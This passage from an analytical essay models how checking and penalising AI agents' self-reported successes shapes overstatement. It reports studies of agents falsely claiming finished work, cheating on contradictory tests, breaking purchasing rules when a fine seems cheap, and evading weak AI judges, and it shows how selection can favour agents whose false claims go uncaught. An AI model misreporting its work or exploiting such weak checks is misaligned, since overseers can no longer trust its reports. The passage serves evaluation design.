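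Writing ρ for the correlation, overstatement holds steady when

λ = −ρσp/[(1 − *p*)σs − *s*ρσp].

At a correlation of +0.3, this is −0.24, so with a penalty of 4 the threshold rises from 20% to about 25%. At −0.3, it is +0.19, and the threshold falls to about 16%. In that pool, more capable agents also tend to be more honest, so overstatement begins to shrink even while a false claim still benefits an agent on average.

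The first threshold stays where it was because, as in the additive model, correlation doesn't change which trait responds more.

The thresholds can be far apart, as they are for the twelve models in OverclaimBench, where the correlation was +0.52. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation and a penalty of 4, coverage would begin to grow faster than overstatement once the selector checked about 7% of claims, but overstatement would begin to shrink only at about 36%. With a penalty of 1, the figures are 18% and 90%. With no penalty, even checking every claim would not shrink overstatement. The correlation is only a rough estimate, but a selector who used the simple rule of 1/(1 + *k*) would have checked far too few claims to shrink overstatement.

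### Rarer checks with heavier penalties

Both thresholds depend on *v* and *k* only through the product *v*(1 + *k*), so a selector can check half as often and still reach the same threshold if 1 + *k* doubles. In the example pool, agents claim success on 65 of every 100 tasks. Reaching the second threshold without a penalty requires checking all 65 claims. A penalty of 1 reduces that to about 33 checks, a penalty of 4 to 13, and a penalty of 9 to 6 or 7.

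Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, described this trade-off for criminal law. He assumed that people commit an offense when its expected benefit to them exceeds what they could gain by using their time in other ways. If offenders are indifferent to risk, only the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment matters. A government could then spend less on police and courts by catching very few offenders and punishing them very severely. Becker noted that English-speaking countries tended to do roughly this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

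In the present model, the "punishment" is 1 + *k*, the whole difference between an undetected false claim and a detected one. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which studies AI agents that must justify their proposals to an auditor, derives the same condition. Misreporting stops being advantageous when the probability of detection, multiplied by the sum of the gain and the loss, reaches the gain, allowing for any difference in effort between a false report and an honest one. With a gain of 1, a loss of *k* and equal effort, the condition is *v*(1 + *k*) = 1.

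But trading frequent checks for larger penalties is worse for a selector than the formula suggests, because expected scores don't show how much results vary with which claims are checked. Suppose an agent fails seven tasks out of ten but claims to have completed all ten. It gets a perfect score of 10 if none of its seven false claims is checked. The chance of this is less than 1% if the selector checks half of all claims with a penalty of 1, 21% if it checks 20% with a penalty of 4, and 48% if it checks 10% with a penalty of 9. The agent's expected score is 3 in each case, the same as that of an honest agent with three successes. But a selector who keeps the top tenth of agents after ten tasks would fill many of the places with agents whose false claims went unchecked.

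Adding tasks reduces the problem, but slowly. If the agent fails 70 out of 100 tasks and reports them all as successes, random checking alone gives its score a standard deviation of 8 points in the first arrangement, 17 in the second and 25 in the third.

In Becker's analysis, if offenders enjoy risk, raising the probability of conviction deters them more than an equal percentage increase in the punishment. Becker cites early studies of seven felonies in which this seemed to be the case. Fixed configurations have no taste for risk, but a selector who keeps only the highest scores still rewards gambles, because a very bad score is no worse for a candidate than a mediocre one. When evaluations are short, more frequent checks with milder penalties are therefore safer than rarer checks with harsher ones, even if *v*(1 + *k*) is the same.

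Unless checks are perfectly accurate, heavy penalties can also harm applicants who are wrongly accused. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that a firm will choose severe penalties and little detection if it doesn't bear that harm, while a planner who counts it audits more and punishes less.

A heavy penalty can also lead to less checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a "solver" that may give misleading answers and an auditor that earns a reward for catching them but loses some reward for each audit. If penalties make the solver honest, audits rarely catch anything, so the auditor does fewer of them. In the notation used here, the two balance when the auditing rate is 1/(1 + *k*). At that point the share of honest answers depends on the auditor's gains and losses, not on the penalty, because the auditor responds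 to a heavier penalty by auditing less. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this balance isn't stable, and they keep adjusting the rewards during training instead. The selection model holds *v* fixed, but a real developer who finds few false claims may well be tempted to stop looking for them.

### Selection does not need the agent to expect a penalty

Becker's offenders consider the punishment beforehand, and *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to AI misconduct, points out that classical deterrence requires this anticipation. Selection works without it. A configuration that ends every job with "done" may have no information about penalties, but its false claims still lose points, and the selector still drops it. Agarwal and colleagues similarly call a model "incentivized" toward a behavior when the training signal makes that behavior more likely, whether or not the model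 reasons about rewards.

Selection can make a pool more honest only if the candidates differ in honesty, so it can't help if every candidate claims success on exactly half of its failures. Deterrence could improve such a pool immediately if the agents knew about the penalty and responded to it. Deterrence might even work without any checks if the agents believed the threat, whereas penalties affect selection only when agents actually lose points.

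The evidence is mixed on how far current agents respond to announced penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, answering makes sense only if the model is at least 99% confident. The models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost everything, even when told to use their confidence to decide. When Wang and colleagues instead made that decision for the models, by applying the correct rule to each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on a very hard benchmark.

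Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found much the same in small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 90%, equivalent to raising the penalty from 1 to 9, should have increased abstention but instead lowered it by less than a percentage point. Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Moon cites a test in which four frontier models abstained more as the required confidence rose, although at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

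These experiments concern factual questions, whereas *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested five models on coding tasks. In each task, one test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. Half of the runs included a warning that a human auditor would review every change to the files. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of its runs without the warning and 75% with it, while DeepSeek and Qwen did not respond to the warning. Across all models, the warning's effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Telling agents that the specification took priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 runs that included this instruction. Clearer instructions may therefore prevent some of the cheating that seems to call for deterrence.

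Announcing a penalty can make agents break a rule more often. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. The rule required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven of the twelve models followed the rule less often. Gemini 3 Flash went from following it every time to 34% of the time. This is arguably what Becker would predict, since an unlikely fine of $2,400 has a lower expected cost than a certain extra charge of $2,400. Announcing a rate of checking and a penalty below the second threshold could similarly show an agent that it would gain from making false claims.

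Agents also respond much better to incentives when the expected payoffs are calculated for them. When Zhang and colleagues listed the expected payoff of each possible report, their models almost always chose the one with the highest payoff. When the models saw only a description of the auditing policy, they adapted far less. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often agents succeeded at 60 tasks with checkable results, and argues that rewards should depend on verified outcomes and never on an agent's own claims. The evidence so far gives developers little reason to announce checks instead of carrying them out.

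### A search that ignored the reports

One experiment has measured selection and the accuracy of self-reports together. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) had language models play Contexto, a game of guessing a hidden word. The game ranks each guess by how close its meaning is to the hidden word's, and the hidden word itself has rank 1. The models played through an evolutionary search, in which each candidate was a category and three words, and they produced new candidates by altering or combining earlier ones. The search kept the five candidates with the best ranks as parents for the next generation.

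With each proposal, the model stated the probability that its best word would rank among the top 100. Over 200 runs, these probabilities were far too high. Qwen-3 14B gave an average probability of 47.7% but succeeded 10.0% of the time, overstating its chances by a factor of 4.8. The factor was 6.1 for Gemma-4 12B and 9.3 for Ministral-3 14B.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether selection favored accurate reports by comparing candidates that the search kept with similar ones that it discarded, across 1,214 selection events. The kept candidates had slightly larger errors in their stated probabilities and slightly smaller errors on a coarser four-step scale, but either difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy also did not pass from parents to offspring, with correlations of −0.02 and +0.06 across 1,018 pairs.

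The model predicts this result. The search used exact outcomes and ignored the reports, which is equivalent to checking every claim and giving false ones no credit but no further penalty (*v* = 1, *k* = 0). λ is then zero, the score depends only on real success, and overstatement should neither grow nor shrink unless it is correlated with capability.

But the result has a simpler explanation, so it doesn't confirm the model. All the candidates in a run came from the same language model with the same reporting instructions, so they probably had no lasting differences in reporting for selection to act on. The lack of inheritance supports this. Even if the search had rewarded confident reports and kept the candidates that happened to make them, their offspring might have been no more confident than the rest.

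The test also couldn't rule out a modest effect. When Pan and colleagues selected at random instead of by rank, they again found no preference for accurate reports, but they state that this was not an equivalence test and so doesn't show that the two rules affect reporting identically. A single result at λ = 0 also can't show what happens at higher or lower values. Confirming the thresholds would take selection at several values of *v* and *k*, from a pool of configurations with stable differences in reporting.

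The size of the overstatement may not carry over to other agents either, because the models were small and were predicting whether a guess would succeed, not reporting on finished work. In *AutoformBench* (2026), where much stronger agents wrote formal mathematics that a program could grade, only 10 of 2,969 final reports disagreed with the grader, all of them false claims of success.

Selection on outcomes does not affect reporting, so an obvious remedy is to select for accurate reports as well. Pan and colleagues warn that once the search rewards stated confidence, confidence becomes a target and may stop being useful evidence about the agent. In their data, a model that always stated a 0% chance of success would have had an average error of only 7 to 12 percentage points, far less than the real models had, but its reports would not have helped distinguish good guesses from bad ones.

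The score *W* avoids that trap, because an agent that admits failure every time earns nothing for its successes. Agents could still learn to satisfy the check without becoming more honest. Pan and colleagues suggest either hiding the grading of reports from the model or grading reports on separate proposals that aren't used for selection, but they tested neither.

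## Checks that miss false claims or flag true ones

Real checks sometimes miss false claims and flag true ones. For example, a test suite can pass a broken program, and an automatic grader can reject "0.5" because its answer key contains "1/2". Suppose a check catches a false claim with probability *d* and wrongly flags a true one with probability *f*. The accurate checks considered so far have *d* = 1 and *f* = 0.

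### The new thresholds

An agent now loses points for a false claim only if the selector checks it and the check catches it, which happens with probability *vd*. The net return on a false claim becomes

λ = 1 − *vd*(1 + *k*),

so if capability and overstatement are independent, overstatement begins to shrink when

*v* > 1/[*d*(1 + *k*)].

With a penalty of 4 points, a selector whose check catches every false claim must check 20% of claims to remove the average gain from making a false one. If the check catches only 60% of false claims, the selector must check 33%. If it catches only 15%, a false claim still earns 0.25 points on average even when the selector checks every claim. No amount of checking removes the gain when *d*(1 + *k*) is below 1, where *d* is the share of false claims the check catches and *k* is the penalty.

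A heavier penalty brings the threshold down again, but false alarms make honest agents pay for it too. A true success now earns, on average,

1 − *vf*(1 + *k*).

Suppose the selector checks every claim, gives one point for each it accepts and deducts 19 for each it flags as false. If it wrongly flags 5% of true claims, a true success earns zero points on average, so an honest agent that finishes 90 tasks in 100 has the same expected score as an honest agent that finishes none. In short evaluations, the result depends on luck. An agent with ten true successes has a 60% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores −10 or lower. If the penalty is 24 points, each true success loses a quarter of a point on average. The agent that finishes 90 tasks then has an expected score of −22.5, while one that never claims success gets 0. Such a rule favors configurations that seldom claim success, regardless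 of their capability.

False claims lose points and true ones still earn them only when *v*(1 + *k*) lies between 1/*d* and 1/*f*. If the check flags 60% of false claims (*d* = 0.6) and 5% of true ones (*f* = 0.05), that range is wide, from 1.7 to 20. It narrows as *f* approaches *d*. A true claim earns *v*(1 + *k*)(*d* − *f*) more than a false one on average, so a check that flags both equally often adds noise without giving true claims any advantage.

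The difference *d* − *f* is known as Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a language model learning from an unreliable grader and finds that wrong answers disappear if the index is positive and dominate if it is negative. A positive index is not enough when agents are selected on their claims. True claims then earn more than false ones, but a false claim can still earn more than an admission of failure, which earns 0.

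Checks differ in whether they more often miss false claims or flag true ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic graders that developers use in training. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. An AI grader accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Program tests tend to err by accepting incorrect code. In one study, an automated attacker found incorrect code changes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

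Even the rule-based grader, which never missed a wrong answer, would lower the scores of true successes under a heavy penalty. If the selector checked every claim with it and deducted 9 points per flag, a true success would lose 0.04 points on average.

### Asking an AI model to read the record

Advani tested how well language models catch false claims when they read the record of an agent's run and judge the outcome, which Advani describes as the standard way to monitor agents. Most of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program grades each run by comparing the final state of the simulated environment with the correct one.

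Eight models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the phrases in the agent's closing message. About 36% ended with a false claim, for example that a refund had gone through. Another 44% ended with an admission or a handover to a human, and the rest were unclear. Human labels matched the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking.

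In the second dataset, AppWorld, agents write "success" or "fail" into a database, so their wording doesn't matter. The two agent designs that never admit failure wrote "success" at the end of 2,602 runs. Of the other two designs' 1,879 reports on failed tasks, 1,425 (75.8%) falsely claimed success. That rate ranged from 67% to 89% across four older models.

In tau2-bench, false success accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can independently check the state of things. Nobody was selecting these agents, so a penalty can't explain the difference. Perhaps a customer who can see that the problem remains says so before the agent closes the case. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only such domain, has just 15 false successes, and differs from the others in other ways.

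Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Advani tried five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five sets of instructions each, and the best result was 0.64. Three of the judges were also given the full task specification, including the expected actions, and did no better than 0.63.

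Advani's explanation is that confident wording persuaded the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with confident closing messages than for runs that admitted failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, since an admission is good evidence of failure. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message helped four of the five judges but raised none of them above 0.64. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. A selector who relied on judges like these would tend to keep the agents that sound most certain.

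### Simple detectors

Much simpler detectors did better than the judges. Advani trained them on labeled runs to recognize false successes from the words and word pairs in the closing message. On tasks outside the training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. When one detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. The best judge caught 13% when flagging the same share of runs.

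That last comparison exaggerates the detector's advantage. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the detector screened and about 45% of those the judge screened. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of the runs can catch only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so it gives a fairer comparison.

On AppWorld, the detectors scored up to 0.95 and the judges at most 0.54. But the test included no real successes. The task was to tell false successes from admitted failures, which a selector can already do by reading the agent's report. A judge that correctly recognized every run as a failure would score only about 0.5.

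The next table applies the new threshold to four of these checks, with a penalty of 4.

| Check | False claims caught (*d*) | True claims flagged (*f*) | Share of claims to check | Value of a true success at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based grader, mathematics | 100% | 10% | 20% | 0.90 |
| AI grader, mathematics | 66% | 16% | 30% | 0.76 |
| Word-based detector, customer service | 72% | 5% | 28% | 0.93 |
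| Best AI judge, customer service | 13% | 8% | Even 100% is too little | – |

(The mathematics rates come from Gupta and Joshi, treating each answer as a claim of success. The customer service rates are calculated from Advani's results at 10% flagging.)

With a penalty of 9, the AI judge would be usable in principle if the selector checked 77% of claims, but a true success would then be worth only about 0.4 points.

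The detectors may not transfer to other work. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest detector's AUROC back to between 0.79 and 0.83. Detectors trained on agents from 2024 reached at most 0.73 on the newer agents. A selector would therefore have to keep collecting verified examples, which would require another, more reliable check.

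### Checkers that share the agent's mistakes

Asadolahi and colleagues explain why a selector may not be able to improve a weak judge by using a stronger model or several models together. They study agents that grade their own memories, where an inflated grade can compound as the agent reuses the memory. Their basic argument also applies to a single correction of any inflated score.

Suppose that an agent's grade for its own attempt is too high by *b*, and that a checker's grade for the same attempt is off by *n*. Moving the agent's grade a fraction α of the way toward the checker's leaves an error of

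(1 − α)*b* + α*n*.

If the checker makes the same mistake as the agent, *n* equals *b* and the error stays at *b* for any α. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, the inflation shrinks to (1 − α)*b* and the correction adds only some noise.

Under the error-independence assumption of Asadolahi and colleagues, a useful checker's grades must track the truth, and its errors must not be correlated with the agent's bias. They describe this condition as necessary, but their proof establishes a weaker one, under which a checker that shares some of the agent's errors can still help. In the proof, β*b* is the part of the checker's error that follows the agent's. If β is 1 or more, moving the grades toward the checker's always makes the errors more variable. If β is below 1, a small enough correction still helps, though the possible benefit shrinks as β rises.

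In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 300 of its own answers to factual questions, and the correlation between its grades and the truth was only 0.22. Correcting the grades with the largest GPT-5.4 model raised the correlation to 0.32, while using the smallest lowered it to 0.06. Averaging three GPT-5.4 models gave 0.27. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. This checker's errors were almost uncorrelated with the agent's bias (0.05, compared with 0.31 for the largest GPT-5.4 model). But it was also far more accurate, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from the independence of its errors and how much from its greater accuracy. The questions were also unusually hard, and only 15 of the 144 answers that the agent had marked correct were right.

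The experiment on database queries used a more ordinary task, turning 1,534 questions into SQL, a database language. The correction method, LUCID, has no access to the correct answers. It flags a memory if its stored query fails to run, gives inconsistent results, returns nothing, or searches for a name or phrase missing from the question. About 90% of the flagged memories were wrong, compared with about 46% of all memories. Lowering the grades of flagged memories raised the agent's score from 54.0% to 56.9%. The gain was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in another that used a different question order.

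LUCID misses many wrong memories, but correcting some of them is still better than correcting none, as long as enough of its flags are right. If a correct flag helps as much as a mistaken one hurts, flagging is worthwhile whenever more than half of the flags are correct. The result supports using evidence from running the queries, but it doesn't rule out that a stronger judge would also have helped, because Asadolahi and colleagues didn't try an AI judge on this task.

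Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Two checks that each catch 60% of false claims together catch 84% if their misses are independent, but still only 60% if they miss the same claims. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Because their errors were correlated, the nine judges were worth about two independent ones. Even their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

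A stronger judge can still be useful. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models solve 86 competition mathematics problems eight times each and then choose among their own answers. GPT-5.4-mini found a correct answer to 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one for only 41.9%. Compared with letting the model choose for itself, using a stronger model from another family as the judge improved accuracy by 3.5 points, while using a weaker one reduced it by 2.3 points.

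An AI judge can also draw on evidence beyond the agent's account. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave the model that screens an agent's memories access to program exit codes, visible test results and error messages. The system beat ReasoningBank, the self-judging memory described earlier, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 7.9 points. Much of the gain came from reusing the verdicts when retrieving and revising memories, but a version that used them only to decide what to store still beat ReasoningBank in most cases.

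### Overstatement that checks rarely catch

So far *d* has been the same for every agent. In practice, some agents' false claims are harder to catch than others', perhaps because the agents write more convincingly or because their mistakes are subtler. With its own value of *d*, an agent that makes false claims has an expected score per task of

*p*[1 − *vf*(1 + *k*)] + (1 − *p*)*s*[1 − *vd*(1 + *k*)].

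If two agents are otherwise alike, the one with the lower *d* scores higher. More frequent checks and heavier penalties both widen the gap. An agent doesn't need to plan to avoid detection, because the selector drops the agents whose false claims it catches most often.

In one example pool, every agent completes 40% of its tasks. A third of the agents report honestly, and the rest claim success on half of their failures. Checks catch 90% of the false claims from half of these overstaters, but only 20% from the other half. The selector knows that its checks catch 55% of false claims on average. With a penalty of 4, that puts the threshold at 36%, so the selector checks 40% of claims to be safe. The checks never flag a true claim, and the selector keeps the third of the agents with the highest expected scores.

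| Per 100 tasks | Expected score | False claims made | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Easily caught overstaters | 16 | 30 | 10.8 |
| Rarely caught overstaters | 58 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Average before selection | 38 | 20 | 4.4 |
| Average after selection | 58 | 30 | 2.4 |

The selector keeps only the rarely caught overstaters. False claims rise by half, while the number caught falls by 45%. A developer who tracked only the number of detections would conclude that the penalties were working. With this penalty, the selector would have to check every claim just to remove the rarely caught agents' advantage over the honest ones.

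Several studies suggest that detection rates vary in this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. At a penalty of 4, the threshold would be 29% for the weak models, but no amount of checking would be enough for the stronger ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined program tests that sometimes pass wrong code. The errors did little harm to training on average, but nearly half of the reward given by mistake went to code with real bugs. These cases were concentrated in tasks that an analysis of the code could identify in advance. An agent whose failures fell on those tasks would seldom be caught.

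OverclaimBench provides another example, because it counts a file as read if the agent read even one line of it. Smyth and colleagues found that some runs that touched every file still left many lines unread. An agent that glances at every file and claims to have read them all in full passes this check, while one that reads all but one file carefully and makes the same claim fails it. The rule suits a study designed to avoid false accusations, but using it to penalize agents during selection would favor those that skim.

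### Correcting the count of detections

A selector who knows the error rates of a check can estimate how many claims are really false. If *x* is the false share of all claims, the check flags a share *q* = *xd* + (1 − *x*)*f* of those it examines, so

*x* = (*q* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for scores from AI judges. It works only while *d* and *f* stay the same. Before selection in the example, it correctly estimates that 33% of claims are false. After selection, using the old *d* of 55%, it estimates 16%, but the true figure has risen to 43%.

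Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar error with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge had rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Some of Gemma's correct answers may have rested on poor reasoning, which the judge was right to reject, but a selector who wanted correct answers would still have chosen the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model, so a selector would have to measure them again for the agents it keeps.

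The correction fails completely when a check misses everything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects. The AI judge inside the system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. None of these notes counted as a failure, because the check that could block a release responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

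## When the worst penalty is removal

A selector can deduct any number of points for a false claim, but once a configuration has too few points to be kept, further deductions change nothing. The largest penalty that selection alone can impose is therefore disqualification, which means removing a configuration after detecting a false claim. This penalty is often small, because a configuration can lose only its chance of being kept. If a selector keeps one candidate in ten, that chance is only 10% for a typical honest configuration.

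Inflating a score can improve a candidate's chance of being kept even when it doesn't raise the expected score. Suppose that honest scores follow a normal distribution, that 10% of honest candidates would pass the cut-off, and that one configuration always adds one standard deviation to its score. The selector checks half of the candidates, and a configuration caught inflating its score loses the added amount and as much again. The inflation gains nothing on average, because half is the threshold 1/(1 + *k*) for a penalty of 1, but the configuration has a 20% chance of being kept, twice that of an honest one. It passes 39% of the time when unchecked, and being caught usually makes no difference, because its honest score would usually have missed the cut-off anyway.

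### The condition for one audited report

Let *c* now stand for the score that a configuration would get in this evaluation if it reported honestly, luck included, and let *t* be the cut-off. An honest configuration gets a place with probability P(*c* above *t*). A configuration that always adds *m* points needs only a *c* above *t* − *m*, but it must also escape the check. If the selector audits each candidate's report with probability *v*, and an audit always exposes the inflation and disqualifies the configuration, its chance of a place is (1 − *v*)P(*c* above *t* − *m*). Adding *m* points therefore pays when

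*v* < 1 − P(*c* above *t*)/P(*c* above *t* − *m*).

With normal scores and an *m* of one standard deviation, the selector has to check about 74% of candidates at a cut-off that 10% of honest candidates would pass, 89% at one that 1% would pass, and 95% at one that 0.1% would pass. The share rises because the same inflation increases a configuration's chance of passing by a larger factor at a stricter cut-off: about 4 times at the first, 9 times at the second and 18 times at the third. At the third cut-off, the selector therefore has to remove about 17 of every 18 inflated reports that would otherwise pass.

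These figures hold however many candidates inflate their scores, provided the selector always fills the same share of places. When the selector checks 74% of candidates, honest and inflating configurations both have a 10% chance of passing the first cut-off. Any mix of the two therefore fills a tenth of the places, and the cut-off does not change.

Even a 95% verification rate may not be enough, because the calculation assumes that the configuration inflates every score, including those that would have passed honestly, and so sometimes loses a place it had already earned. A configuration that inflates only when it would otherwise miss the cut-off has nothing to lose, so it gains from inflating at any verification rate below 100%. It would need to know its own result and the cut-off, and a prompt that states the score required for deployment would reveal the cut-off.

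### When good candidates are far ahead

How much checking a strict cut-off requires depends on how quickly very high scores become rare in the upper tail of *c*. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*. Power laws have heavy tails, the normal distribution has a light tail, and the exponential distribution marks the boundary. In a power law with exponent 3, the probability of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1, so doubling the cut-off makes passing one-eighth as likely.

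| Honest candidates who would pass | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 63% | 85% |
| 1% | 89% | 63% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 63% | 27% |

(Share of candidates the selector must check to make adding 1 point unprofitable. The exponential distribution has a rate of 1 and the power law an exponent of 3. One point is one standard deviation in the first two columns and about 1.15 in the third.)

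With exponential scores, adding one point multiplies the chance of passing by about 2.7 at any cut-off above 1. With the power law, this factor shrinks as the cut-off rises. At the cut-off of 10 in the last row of that column, honest candidates who pass score 15 on average, so lowering the cut-off by one point admits relatively few others. With normal scores, candidates who pass the equivalent cut-off exceed it by only about 0.3 points on average. A fixed amount of overstatement therefore affects a strict selector's choices less when a few candidates really are far better than the rest.

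That is unlikely to help a selector who ranks agents by success rate, because no agent can complete more than 100% of the tasks. If honest success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a selector with a cut-off of 95% would have to check 67% of candidates to stop them from gaining by adding ten percentage points to their reported rates. With a cut-off of 99%, the selector would have to check 91%. Heavy tails are more plausible for measures without an upper limit, such as the money an agent earns.

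### When overstatement has the heavier tail

The calculation gave every inflating configuration the same *m*. If some configurations overstate far more than others, the tail of overstatement also matters, and a heavy tail of overstatement harms the selector. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, using the goal-plus-discrepancy model introduced earlier. Here the goal is capability, the discrepancy is overstatement plus luck, and the measure is the reported score. For most of their results, they assume that goal and discrepancy are independent.

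When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, this is the benign case again, and the correlation between measure and goal fades very slowly. When the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy is exponential, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. A power-law discrepancy is worse. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value among the selected candidates first rises and then falls back to what a random choice would give, and the correlation between measure and goal within the selected group can drop to about −0.5. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. A heavier tail for the goal makes the measure more reliable at the extreme, as in the last column of the table.

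El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that, when the discrepancy has a thick tail, the fraction of candidates kept should be no smaller than the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, this means keeping at least about half of the candidates. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This seems too cautious as a general rule. In one of their examples, where goal and discrepancy both follow power laws, the rule would allow selection only down to the top 1 in 256, but the harm appears only around the top one in four million.

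A toy recommendation system illustrates the danger. Its measure underestimates how addictive the recommendations are. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure correlated with the goal at 0.8. The algorithm that ranked highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available scored 56,539.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) reached matching results in *Whether or Where?* for a program that generates several answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. They also assumed independent errors.

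They then looked for misleading high scores in real data, using 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average. In three of those six, taking the highest-scoring answer did worse than choosing at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points. Such failures therefore seem to be uncommon with reward models and 32 candidates. But the study did not test scores based on agents' descriptions of their own work, and a method that works with few candidates could still fail with more. The winner of 64 candidates comes from the top 1% of the score distribution almost half the time, compared with about a tenth of the time for the winner of ten. Testing a selection method on ten candidates therefore tells a developer little about how it will behave on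 a thousand.

### When weaker candidates overstate more

Without independence, strict selection can fail even if every distribution is normal. For example, a pool might contain two equally large groups of configurations. The first is capable and honest, and its reports average 10 points above a baseline, with a standard deviation of 5. The second is less capable and overstates by widely varying amounts, so its reports average 0 points above the baseline, with a standard deviation of 10. A cut-off 10 points above the baseline admits half of the honest group and 16% of the overstaters. At 20 points, it admits 2.3% of each group. At 30, the selected group contains about 43 overstaters for every honest configuration.

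*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives the general condition for right and wrong answers with normally distributed scores. Choosing the highest score helps at first and then does harm if right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. The turn comes at roughly

exp[(difference in averages)²/(2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

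candidates. (The approximation is crude for small pools. It gives 7 for the two groups above, but their best reports actually draw level when each group has about 30 members.)

Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for errors whose spread depends on quality. If the spread is largest for below-average candidates, a strict enough selection does worse than a random choice, even when the errors are normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a slightly heavier tail where the goal is lower. That difference is enough to make the selected candidates' average goal value fall without limit as selection gets stricter.

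Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption throughout. In their heavy-tailed example, the goal has an average of 1, the discrepancy follows a power law overall, and candidates with a lower goal tend to have a larger discrepancy. Among candidates whose discrepancy is more than ten times its minimum, the average goal is 1/100 if the exponent is 2 and 1/1,000 if it is 3. The average is lower with an exponent of 3 because the tail is lighter, which makes extreme discrepancies so rare that almost only the very worst candidates have them. A selector therefore can't judge the risk from the overall distribution of overstatement alone, and would also have to know which candidates have the extreme discrepancies.

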